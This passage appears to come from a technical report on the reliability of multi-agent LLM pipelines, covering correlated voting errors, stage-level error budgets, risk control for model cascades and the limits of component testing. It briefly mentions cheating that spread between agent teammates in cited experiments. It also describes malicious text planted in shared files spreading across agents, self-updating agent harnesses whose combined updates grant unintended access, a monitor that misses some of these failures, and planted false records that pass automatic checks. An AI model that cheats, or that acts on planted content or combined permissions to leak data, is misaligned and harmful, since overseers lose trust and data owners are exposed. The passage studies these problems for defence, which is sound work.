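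*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule for majority votes. As the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Correlation that never makes the wrong answer the favourite only slows the improvement. To show by how much, the paper calculates how many independent voters would give an equally stable vote:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

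Here n is the number of voters and r is the correlation between them. The denominator is the same factor that widened the stack of correlated metal plates. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Measured correlations are often higher than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine model judges, so the nine together were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of the errors on those items came from judges overusing the label "contradiction".

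Using different companies' models helps, but it doesn't make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other, which is about twice the rate expected by chance or more. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. Replacing weaker models with stronger ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

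In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a much smaller study from 2026, all four models tested were wrong on six of 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though there were too few cases to tell how often this happens.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The vote still got some of these wrong because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

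When shared errors limit a vote, it may be better to spend the money on one longer attempt. Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent whose error rate falls from 16% toward 8% as it thinks longer. If a shared cause makes all votes fail together, the error rate of a large vote approaches 16% times the correlation between the votes' errors. With enough spending, voting therefore has the lower error rate only if that correlation is below about 0.5.

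### Voters and inputs that fail

Voting also requires a way to count the votes. MAKER uses a program that looks for identical answers, and this method hardly ever fails. The firm could compare three copies of a debt figure this way, but two good paragraphs about a company are almost never identical. The Six Sigma Agent groups answers whose meanings seem similar and has a model choose the best one from the largest group. It can match "$5M" with "$5,000,000", but the grouping and the choice can each introduce new errors.

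Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include the voter's own failures in the calculation:

system failure = v + (1 − v) × F

where v is the chance that the voter fails and F is the chance that too many agents fail. However many agents vote, the system fails at least as often as the voter. A voter that fails once in a hundred steps limits a ten-step chain to a success rate of about 90%.

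They tested voting in a pipeline that looks up chemical safety warnings. One agent finds a substance's page on a European Union website, another takes images of the page, and a third reads the warning codes. They repeated only the third agent's work, using three models on nine substances, ten times each. For the seven substances with several codes, the failures were:

| Reader | Failed runs |
|---|---|
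| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but GPT-5-mini alone did slightly better than the vote. The vote failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The remaining two models had to agree, and Qwen had left out a code. Nine substances are too few to show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable. In the researchers' model of the system, a voter that failed 5% of the time would largely cancel the vote's advantage over Gemini, the second-best of the three models.

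Tunctürk and colleagues also point out that repeating the last agent can't correct an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage. If the researcher puts last year's debt in the table, three analysts will agree on the wrong ratio. To catch that error, the firm would have to repeat the researcher's work, starting with the search for the filing. Harmful content can spread in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which malicious text placed in shared files reached 60% to 80% of agents over up to eight handoffs.

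### The 17-fold error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits the amplification to 4.4 times. The current version of the paper explains that these widely quoted figures are "trace-level" estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They don't compare how often the systems fail.

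The ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3 on the paper's separate measure of failed tasks. The differences in average success rates are even smaller (last column of this table).

| Layout | Trace-level amplification | Tasks solved | Failure rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
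| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

A single agent failed on 53% of tasks, so a 17-fold increase in the failure rate would be impossible. The amplification figure also had no significant effect on the success rate once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the systems.

The independent agents didn't vote. The system joined their outputs without comparing them, so their result isn't evidence against voting. They also shared a fixed computing budget, so each had less compute than the single agent did.

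The type of task made a much bigger difference. With a central coordinator, the success rate on financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%, because agents could research company filings, news and operations at the same time. The success rate fell from 57% to 28% on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could craft an object in three steps, while the team used up its budget on messages about a recipe and an inventory that every agent could already see.

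## Dividing an error budget among the stages

Better models, checks and votes all cost money, so a firm that wants 95% of its reports to be acceptable has to decide which stages to spend the money on. It can divide the 5% of reports that may fail among the stages. This works only if the pipeline is certain to meet its target when every stage keeps to its share.

### When the shares can simply be added

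Suppose a report can be wrong only if some stage went wrong. Every failed run then has a first stage that failed. Let eᵢ be the chance that stage i fails when all the stages before it were right. The chance that the first failure happens at stage i is at most eᵢ, so

P(run fails) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Mathematicians call this the union bound. It doesn't require the stages to fail independently, so the firm can use it even if all four agents run on the same model. If the firm splits a 5% budget equally, each stage may fail up to 1.25% of the time. If the stages did fail independently, that limit would rise only to 1.27%, because failures can't cancel each other out as deviations can.

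The firm has to measure each rate under the pipeline's own conditions. Its test of the analyst on 200 clean tables may not do this, because the researcher's tables can be correct and still have odd labels or mixed units. The firm should therefore test the analyst on correct tables that the researcher produced. It doesn't need to know how the analyst handles a wrong table, since the bound already counts any run with a wrong table as a failure. If the reviewer repairs some of those runs, the true failure rate is lower than the bound.

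The bound also fails if the report can be wrong even when every stage does its job, as with the company that sold a division. The firm could set aside 1 percentage point of its 5% error budget for such cases and divide the other 4 points among the stages.

### Equal, proportional and cost-based shares

Equal shares are the simplest choice, but they don't account for how much work each stage does. Another rule divides the budget in proportion to each stage's number of steps. If the researcher takes 30 steps, the analyst ten, and the writer and reviewer five each, a 5% budget allows 0.1% per step, or 3% for the researcher.

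Neither rule includes the cost of making a stage more reliable. Suppose halving a stage's failure rate always doubles its cost, so that a stage with failure rate e costs k/e. Then k might be 1 for the researcher and the analyst, whose figures a program can check, and 4 for the writer. It might be 16 for the reviewer, if only a person can tell whether its changes have made a good draft worse.

At the cheapest split, the firm can't save anything by moving a little of the budget from one stage to another. A small increase in e saves k/e² per unit, so k/e² must be the same at every stage. Each share is therefore proportional to the square root of k:

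eᵢ = E × √kᵢ / (√k₁ + √k₂ + … + √kₙ)

where E is the total budget. The square roots here are 1, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 8.

| Stage | k | Equal shares | Shares by steps | Shares by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 1 | 1.25% | 3% | 0.625% |
| Analyst | 1 | 1.25% | 1% | 0.625% |
| Writer | 4 | 1.25% | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Reviewer | 16 | 1.25% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Total cost | | 1,760 | 4,133 | 1,280 |

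The cost-based split is 27% cheaper than equal shares. Making the shares proportional to k itself would cost 1,760, the same as equal shares. Shares proportional to the number of steps do badly here because they give the two most expensive stages the smallest error allowances. They would be the best choice if every step were equally expensive to make reliable, because k would then grow with the square of the number of steps.

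The best split also depends on how cost rises as failures become rarer. When voting works well, each tenfold reduction in errors takes roughly the same number of extra votes, so each stage's best share of the error budget is proportional to the price of those votes. With prices across four stages in the ratio 1:1:4:16, that split saves only 13% compared with equal shares.

Some stages also have a minimum failure rate that more spending can't reduce. If the writer stage can't get below 2%, the other three have to share the remaining 3%, and the lowest total cost rises from 1,280 to 1,400.

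The firm probably won't know these cost curves in advance, but it could compare specific improvements, such as a second check on the researcher's table and a better model for the writer, by how many failures each would prevent for the same money. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends a similar comparison for online services, based on each project's estimated effect on the error budget.

### A failure budget for reusing checked results

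*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, published in October 2026, applies the union bound to a chain with a check after every step. If a result passes, the system keeps it and moves on. If it fails, the model retries from the last accepted result, and the task stops if any step uses up its R attempts.

A step can therefore fail by accepting a wrong result or by running out of attempts. Suppose that, starting from correct work, at most a share α of accepted results are wrong and the check rejects at most a share ρ of attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves that

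P(N steps fail) ≤ N × (α + ρᴿ)

More attempts reduce ρᴿ but leave α unchanged, so they can guarantee a failure rate of at most δ only if N × α is below δ. Here α is the error rate that remains after the check (q in the earlier checkpoint formula), not the false accept rate.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, half of all attempts are rejected, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the task succeeds more than 95.6% of the time. The whole task could take up to 1,200 attempts, but the expected number is below 200.

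The firm's reports take 50 steps, so a 5% budget requires α to be below 0.1%. The checkpoint with 20% false accepts and 10% false rejects left 1.2% of results wrong, about twelve times the limit. Requiring three such checks to all accept a result would leave 0.06% wrong, and seven attempts per step would then be enough. That calculation assumes the checks make independent mistakes, but model judges often accept the same wrong answers.

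Repeated attempts at one step must be independent of each other, which they aren't if the agent keeps its failed attempt in its context. Different steps don't have to be independent. The limits on α and ρ must also hold for every correct result that an earlier stage might pass on, and an average from separate tests of each stage doesn't establish that they do.

The experiments don't test the guarantee. In one, models solved pairs of maths problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time with no information about the first, 57.2% when given the first problem's answer, and 58.3% when also given its reasoning. The problems in each pair were unrelated, and the instructions also differed between prompts, so the gain isn't evidence that reusing checked work helps.

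### A risk budget for a cascade of models

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, from November 2026, divides an error budget among fallback models. Each question starts with the cheapest model and moves to a more expensive one whenever the current model's confidence is below a threshold.

Each extra stage in the firm's chain adds another chance to fail, whereas an extra model in a cascade can reduce the number of errors, because only one model's answer counts. Each stage of the firm's chain works on every report, so its share of the error budget is its failure rate. A model in a cascade uses the budget only when it accepts its own answer and that answer is wrong. If it accepts its answers to ten of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong, its error rate on those answers is 20%, but it uses only 2 percentage points of the total budget.

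Before the cascade goes into use, each model has to pass a test on its own set of graded questions. If the model accepts m wrong answers in a set of n questions, it passes when

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ its share of the budget

If any model fails, the system switches to a fallback policy chosen in advance. The paper proves that the expected rate of accepted wrong answers stays within the total budget, even if the models' errors are correlated.

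This guarantee holds on average over all the test samples the developer might have drawn. The average includes samples on which the cascade fails its test and isn't used, which count as zero accepted errors. A particular cascade that passed may therefore still exceed the budget. The guarantee also doesn't count wrong answers from the fallback. The proof assumes that test questions and future questions are interchangeable and that the models generate answers in the same way for both. A model update may break the second assumption.

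The main experiments allowed up to 45% of answers to be wrong but still accepted. They used three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 300 test questions from each of three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy, followed by cost relative to a simple routing method.

| Benchmark | Equal shares | Cost-based shares | Middle model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.0%, 1.55 | 83.3%, 1.29 | 85.0%, 1.10 |
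| GSM8K | 78.3%, 1.28 | 75.3%, 1.11 | 86.7%, 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 66.3%, 1.66 | 65.0%, 1.11 | 69.3%, 1.07 |

Cost-based shares saved 13% to 33% compared with equal shares but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3 points. The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cost-based cascade on all three benchmarks. It had no certificate, but its error rate was at most 31%, well below the 45% budget.

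The cost-based rule gave the largest share of the error budget to the cheapest model, but the firm spends least when its most expensive stage gets the largest share. A cheap model that is allowed more mistakes can answer more questions, which saves calls to the expensive models. In a chain, every stage has to run, so the firm saves money by allowing more mistakes at the stage where reliability costs most.

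With fixed shares, a system can also fail even though it meets its overall target. On GSM8K with a 25% budget, the three models' test results added up to 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the third model's result was 3.12%, just above its 3.07% share. The union bound requires only the total to be within the budget, so the firm could let one stage use what another has left over. It would need fresh test data to confirm a split that it chose after seeing the results.

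### Budgets that agents spend over time

Once the pipeline is in use, the firm can track how quickly failures use up the budget. This burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the allowed rate. If the budget is 5% and 10 of the first 100 reports are bad, the burn rate is 2, and at that pace the budget will run out halfway through the quarter.

Microsoft's draft specification *Agent SRE Governance* (2025) sets default targets for agents, including 99.5% of tasks completed successfully over 30 days and 99.9% of tool calls using the right tool over seven days. A burn rate of 2 triggers a warning, and a rate of 10 triggers a critical alert. When the error budget is gone, the system can send an alert, stop new deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off.

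The draft's formula for the burn rate wrongly divides the budget by the length of the period in seconds before comparing it with the failure rate. An agent that fails at exactly the allowed rate over 30 days would get a burn rate of 2,592,000 instead of 1, so almost any failure would trigger both alerts.

Other work defines objectives for agents in more detail. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a language for writing machine-readable service agreements, with fields for measurement uncertainty and for how much a measure has drifted between two periods. *AgentSLABench* (2026) also scores agents against limits on time and cost. Its coding agent used 95% of its time allowance but only 15% of its cost allowance.

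Several proposals link the budget to autonomy. *The CASE Framework* does so, but its three empirical studies classify reported failures, software tools and company deployments, and none tests that link. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which is also conceptual, proposes limiting autonomy by three budgets, for money, risk and human attention. The attention budget matters because agents that lose autonomy create more work for their reviewers.

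Google applies a related rule to agents that repair faults in its online services, as Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe in *AI in SRE*. Before an agent acts, the system assesses the risk from information such as current incidents and the remaining error budget. If the risk is high, a person has to approve the action. The main repair agent has handled thousands of incidents, but the paper doesn't report what difference the budget makes. The budget also appears to be that of the service under repair, so it doesn't directly measure the agent's mistakes.

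Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, tested a shared running budget in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would accept an unrecoverable loss of $250,000 a day. A price alert then prompted many of the agents to buy at once. When the system checked only each agent's own limits, the company exceeded its loss limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Charging every order to the shared budget before approving it kept all 300 runs within the limit, which puts the chance of exceeding it below about 1.3% at 95% confidence.

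The shared budget let through all routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those after it. A rule that stopped all orders once losses reached the limit worked less well, with losses ending at 2.2 times the limit when the loss figures arrived late. The simulation set its charges from the same distribution that produced the losses, so the charges were correct by design. Mohammadi found that losses could still exceed the budget when the system misjudged the type of order or when losses were correlated in ways not reflected in the charges.

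Chance can also use up a budget. If exactly 5% of the firm's reports are bad in the long run, more than 20 of 400 will be bad in about 44% of quarters. Even at a true rate of 4%, the firm would exceed its budget in about 13% of quarters. A rule that restricts the agents whenever the budget runs out would often restrict them because of chance alone.

### How many trials a small share requires

The probability that a stage with failure rate e completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − e)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than e takes about 3/e trials, all without a failure, because that many trials bring this probability down to 5%.

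| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 1.25% | 239 |
| 0.625% | 478 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Checking the researcher's share of 0.625% therefore takes about 480 trials with no failures, more than the 400 companies the firm covers. A stage whose true failure rate was half its share would pass this test only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials to about 760.

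The cascade method would pass a stage with a 0.625% share of the error budget after only 159 error-free questions, because it controls an average error rate and doesn't give 95% confidence in the stage being tested. At that confidence level, the stage's true error rate could still be as high as 1.9% after 159 error-free questions.

Dividing the budget also makes it harder to prove that the total error stays within it. Testing the four stages separately against their cost-based shares takes 1,314 failure-free trials, while 59 complete reports without a failure are enough to rule out an overall failure rate above 5%. The shares are therefore more useful for planning and for finding the weak stage than for proving that the pipeline meets its target.

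Testing the same cases repeatedly doesn't replace testing new ones. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in the chemical-warning study, but its 90 runs covered only nine substances. Tunctürk and colleagues estimated its failure rate under a range of starting assumptions. Their highest estimate was 3.6% when they counted every run as a separate case and 33.5% when they counted each substance once.

A model update makes the old measurements unreliable, and changing one stage can affect the others. If the firm gives the researcher a new model, the analyst receives different tables, so the firm has to remeasure the analyst too. Google tests its repair agents every night on recent incidents before releasing new versions. A proposed repair counts as correct only if it matches the reference in every detail, such as the exact program and version. The firm could rerun a fixed set of companies after each update,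 but a set of 100 would often miss a rise in the researcher's failure rate from 0.6% to 2%.

### Separate limits for severe failures

Under a budget of 20 bad reports, a revenue figure that is 1.1% off counts the same as a report on the wrong company. Twenty small errors would do little harm, but the firm might lose its clients over 20 reports on the wrong company. The single budget in *The CASE Framework* has the same weakness.

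*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sets a different maximum failure rate for each class of use. For example, a customer service chatbot may fail at most five times in 1,000 requests. A credit decision tool and an internal search tool get separate limits even if they run on the same model.

The firm could do the same for types of error within one report. Giving severe errors a higher weight in a single total isn't enough. If a report on the wrong company counted as ten ordinary failures, the budget of 20 would still allow two such reports each quarter, while a separate limit of 0.1% would allow fewer than one.

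To confirm that limit by testing, the firm would need 2,995 reports without a severe error. That is seven and a half quarters of work, and the firm would probably change models before then. Having a person confirm the company and year on every report before release would be more practical.

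## What tests of single components say about the whole pipeline

An error budget depends on the firm being able to measure each stage and calculate from the results how often whole reports will be right. That calculation works only if each stage behaves in the pipeline as it did when tested alone.

### When component scores predict the whole

Suppose the researcher gets 90% of its tables right, and the analyst computes the right ratios from 97% of clean tables. Multiplying the two scores predicts the right ratios for 87.3% of companies. In the pipeline, however, the analyst works from the researcher's own tables. Some of the correct ones have odd labels or mixed units, so the analyst might handle only 92% of them. It might also notice and repair a fifth of the wrong ones. The true share is then

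0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 84.8%

The forecast leaves out the odd labels, which lower the result, and the repairs, which raise it. These effects partly cancel, so the forecast is only 2.5 points too high.

Component scores predict how well the whole pipeline performs under three conditions. First, the test inputs must resemble the actual output of earlier stages, including its errors. Second, the score must measure what later stages need. A table with correct figures gets a full score even if it omits the sale of a division, which is how component tests miss the decomposition tax. Third, interactions between stages must be small, meaning that improving one stage has about the same effect regardless of the other stages.

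### A small test on tax decisions

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 work out the value-added tax on 40 invented sales, most of them across European borders. Each case required five decisions: the type of product, the country whose rules apply, the tax rate, any exemption, and whether the seller or the buyer must account for the tax. A program supplied the right answer to each decision. Santos divided the decisions among one, two, three or five agents and ran each arrangement five times per case, for 200 runs per arrangement.

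Santos describes the product of the step scores as a baseline but reports only where each failed run first went wrong. Those counts allow a small test of the product rule because some arrangements share identical agents. In the three-agent version, one agent chooses the product type, another chooses the country, and a third makes the remaining decisions. The first two also work in the five-agent version, where they made the first error in 6 of 200 runs. The third also works in the two-agent version, where it always received correct inputs and failed in 34 of 200 runs. The product rule therefore predicts a success rate of 97% × 83%, or 80.5%, for the three-agent version, compared with a measured rate of 83%.

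This is close, but with only 40 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 92%. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the agents handled the same cases in both places, passed on records in a fixed format, and received real output from the previous stage.

Scores carried over less well when the division of work changed. The last decision in the pipeline was who accounts for the tax. In runs that were correct up to that point, the agent got this decision wrong 10% of the time when it also chose the rate and the exemption, as in the two-agent version, and 20% of the time when it made only that decision. The model and the tools were the same, so a single score for the decision would have been misleading. Santos measured overall accuracy of 72% with one agent, 83% with two or three, and 77% with five, but the study was too small to establish which arrangement is best.

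### Better parts and a worse system

Improving a component can make the whole system worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement and demonstrate it in a vision system of the kind that self-driving cars use. One model estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and other models use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained a new depth model, which reduced the depth test error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors to work with it.

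Both car detectors got slightly worse with the new depth model. One score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the other from 33.6 to 32.8. The new model was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the images were far away. The depth test gave too little weight to errors on distant objects, which affected the car detectors.

One of the two pedestrian detectors' scores fell from 34.4 to 27.6, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. The detector's training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When the researchers trained it on nearby pedestrians only, the new depth model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2, so the detector benefited from the better depth estimates only after its training changed.

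Wu and colleagues also describe errors that cancel out. Suppose the firm's researcher lists costs as negative numbers, against its instructions, and the analyst calculates profit by adding costs to revenue instead of subtracting them. Both stages would fail a component evaluation, but the profit is right. If the firm corrects only the researcher, the analyst will add positive costs to revenue and overstate every company's profit. Language-model agents may be especially prone to this, because a firm that replaces one agent rarely rewrites the next agent's instructions.

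### Choosing a model for each stage

Pipeline builders still need component scores because they can't test every possible pipeline. With ten models and six stages, there are a million combinations. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, reduce the number to test by assuming that better parts make a better system. They assume that each stage has a fixed ranking of models, whatever the other stages use, and that a better model at one stage never harms another stage. Their method goes through the stages one at a time and picks the model with the best score at each, using another language model to estimate the scores. They acknowledge that the assumptions don't always hold.

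In one test, the first stage had to find a question in a table of 200 entries and the second had to answer it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but got the answer wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer the question but often picked the wrong one. No single model used for both stages got more than 30% right, but using Claude for the first stage and Gemini for the second got 100%. A search based only on end-to-end results missed this pair. It settled on GPT-4o mini for both stages because changing either one alone brought no improvement. Scoring each stage separately showed that Claude was better at the first stage even when the final answers were wrong.

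The paper's headline gains over the best single model range from 5% to 70%. The largest came from two tasks with this find-and-solve design. On the other four tasks, which included predicting a program's output and checking facts, the gains were 5 to 9 percentage points.

One of the paper's results casts doubt on the fixed ranking. In a debate system, three stages had the same role, proposing an answer. A fixed ranking would assign the same model to all three, but the method chose GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one example, three copies of GPT-4o all proposed the same wrong answer, a common-cause failure that left the later stages with no correct answer to choose. GPT-4o's usefulness in one stage therefore depended on which models filled the other two.

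### Plans, functions and finished images

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares component and end-to-end results more directly. In each of its 57 tasks, an agent writes software that turns indirect measurements, such as MRI scanner signals, into images. In the first test, the agent wrote a plan, which two experts judged. In the second, it wrote each function, or small unit of code, and the results were checked automatically. In the third, it wrote the complete software and was judged on the finished image. The table shows how many tasks Claude Opus 4.6 completed in the third test, grouped by its results in the first two.

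| | Correct plan | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| All functions correct | 5 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| At least one function wrong | 8 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

The groups are small, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 29% to 96% for the group with 5 successes in 7, and from 3% to 35% for the group with 3 in 22. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the component tests carry some information about the whole pipeline. They don't prove that a good plan causes success, because some tasks may be easier at every stage.

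The component scores greatly underestimated how many tasks the agent would complete. It passed every component test on only 7 tasks (12%) but completed 17 (30%), including 12 on which it had failed at least one component test. On two of the seven tasks with perfect component results, however, it failed to assemble working software, which requires data formats and variable names to match across several files.

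One reason for the pessimism is that the function tests set much tighter tolerances than the finished product needed. Some required agreement with the reference code to one part in ten billion, while the final image could be about 10% worse than the reference and still pass. The agent could also revise the complete software up to five times after seeing how it ran. In one CT-scan task, its functions failed their tests because they followed different conventions from the reference code. It then used error messages and poor images to reach a consistent version by the fifth round.

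The function tests could also overestimate the agent's performance, because they supplied the experts' plan, which the agent didn't have when it wrote the complete software. This resembles testing the analyst only on clean tables.

The surrounding software mattered too. Claude Code, a commercial agent that can install packages and explore files freely, completed 32 of the 57 tasks. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it suggests that a model's component scores in one setting may poorly predict its success in another.

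### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two safe agents can be unsafe together. The proof uses rules of the form "an agent with all of these capabilities also gains that one". The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

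Suppose u₁ is reading confidential files, u₂ is sending email outside the firm, and f is leaking a confidential file. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

If one agent can read the files and another can send email, neither can leak the files alone, but the pair can if the agents can pass files to each other. This failure requires a rule with at least two preconditions, in this case reading the files and sending email. If every capability followed from a single other one, combining two sets of capabilities would make nothing possible that wasn't already possible with one of them, so combining safe sets would always be safe.

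The mathematics is simple, and Spera notes that logicians and security specialists already knew similar results. The proof shows that certifying the parts alone can't certify the system, but a computer can check the combination quickly if it has a complete list of rules. In practice, the hard part is knowing everything the agents could do together.

A proof that such failures are possible also doesn't show how often they occur. Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, found that 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. But most such steps are harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how common unsafe combinations are. Booking a flight, for example, requires both a price and a visa check.

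### Updates that are safe until they meet

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such failures in agents that update their own harness, the software around the model that holds its memory, instructions, skills and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to the people who may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a new bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account, which nobody intended.

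The researchers let an agent based on Qwen3-32B produce ordinary updates from experience, without planting any malicious ones. For each pair of updates, they tested the original harness, the harness with each update alone, and the harness with both. They kept a pair only if the original harness and both single-update versions were safe and neither update made the agent less useful. For groups of three, all seven smaller combinations had to pass, counting the original harness as one.

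| Test set | Updates combined | Combinations that passed all smaller tests | Unsafe when combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 2 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |
| AgentDojo (banking) | 3 | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

A firm that tested every pair of updates would still have missed the 18 failures in groups of three. But an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so some failures could be coincidences that the combination of updates didn't cause. An agent that is unsafe in 5% of runs whatever its updates would fail about 5% of the combined tests, more than the rates on Agent Security Bench. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by inspecting the agent's tool calls and their effects for evidence that the combination had caused each violation.

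The rates differ about tenfold between AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, so neither can serve as a general figure for how common these failures are. AgentDojo's banking tasks were more likely to bring related updates together, while Agent Security Bench covered many unrelated subjects. The study used only one model and took its pairs from tests rather than companies' own agents. It shows that the failures occur without an attacker, at rates too high to ignore in some settings.

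The number of combinations grows quickly. A harness with 10 memories, 10 instructions and 10 tools has 1,300 possible combinations of two or three items, each of a different kind, and a harness with 20 of each has 9,200. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts which items might interact and checks those combinations just before the agent acts on them. It let through 2 of the 22 failures in AgentDojo's pairs and examined about a third of the agent's actions. Checking every action let through one failure but took about three times as long.

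### Auditing the whole chain

These results are a reason to audit the assembled pipeline as well as its agents. An auditor who examined Spera's two agents separately would approve both. To find the leak, the auditor would have to give the agents their real permissions and let them exchange messages. A test of isolated agents would also have missed most of the cheating that spread between teammates in Vaid's experiments.

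An audit of the whole system can also miss failures, because it covers only the combinations that occur during the test. When Zhang and colleagues tried an existing method that tests the entire harness after each update, it still let through 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures. A dangerous combination may first occur months later, when a customer makes a particular request, so a firm would need to check some actions while the pipeline is running.

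Evidence from real incidents would help show how much of this checking is worthwhile. The findings here come from experiments, which can't show how often agents in ordinary use cause harm that tests of each agent alone would have missed. Incident reports would need to record what each agent passed on and what permissions it had, so that investigators could tell whether a failure came from one agent or from the way the agents were combined.

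### Testing stages with real inputs

The simplest way to improve a component evaluation is to test the component on real upstream outputs. The firm could save the researcher's tables for 200 companies, give them to the analyst, and score the analyst's work separately on the correct and the wrong tables. That would supply the 90%, 92% and 20% in the first example. Once the tables are saved, testing each new version of the analyst requires only 200 runs of that one stage.

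A factorial experiment tests every combination of the available options, so it can show whether two improvements work well together, which a replay can't. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) presents software for such experiments and tries it on a pipeline that searches about 500 paragraphs and then answers a question. The experiment combined three search methods, three models and a dummy stage that changed nothing. Each of the 18 pipelines answered 50 questions, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 2. The table shows the average grades for four combinations.

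| Model | No search | Best search method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| gpt-oss-120b (large) | 1.13 | 1.78 |

Someone who started with the small model and no search, and tested one change at a time, would find a gain of 1.23 from adding search and 0.77 from using the large model. Adding both gains to 0.36 predicts a grade of 2.36, which is above the maximum. The actual grade was 1.78. The interaction is the difference between what search adds to the large model and what it adds to the small one:

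(1.78 − 1.13) − (1.59 − 0.36) = −0.58

It is negative because the two improvements partly overlap. A larger model can answer more questions from memory, so finding the relevant paragraph helps it less.

The experiment correctly found no effect from the dummy stage. When Lukassen and colleagues randomly shuffled the grades 500 times, the software reported false effects 4.9% of the time, close to the 5% expected at the test's significance level. Two human experts who graded 61 of the answers largely agreed with the model's grades.

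The main drawback of testing every combination is the number of reports it requires. Three options at each of the firm's four stages make 81 pipelines, or 4,050 reports if each pipeline covers 50 companies. Changing one stage at a time needs only nine pipelines and 450 reports. A fractional design, which tests a chosen subset of the combinations, would need fewer reports than the full experiment but might not distinguish some interactions from one another. The firm could also limit the full experiment to two stages that it suspects interact, such as the researcher and the analyst.

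### Planting faults

Santos also tested the tax pipeline with three kinds of planted fault: agent timeouts, temporary tool failures, and the replacement of one correct record with a false one in the right format. The timeouts and tool failures did little harm because the system tried again. With a single agent, timeouts raised accuracy from 72% to 88%, probably because the forced restart led to about two extra attempts at the whole task, at almost three times the cost.

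The false records lowered accuracy far more, from 83% to 34.5% with two or three agents and from 77% to 31% with five. About nine in ten of these runs still passed the system's automatic checks. The system later replaced the false record in 78% of runs, but often after other agents had used it, and the replacement could also be wrong.

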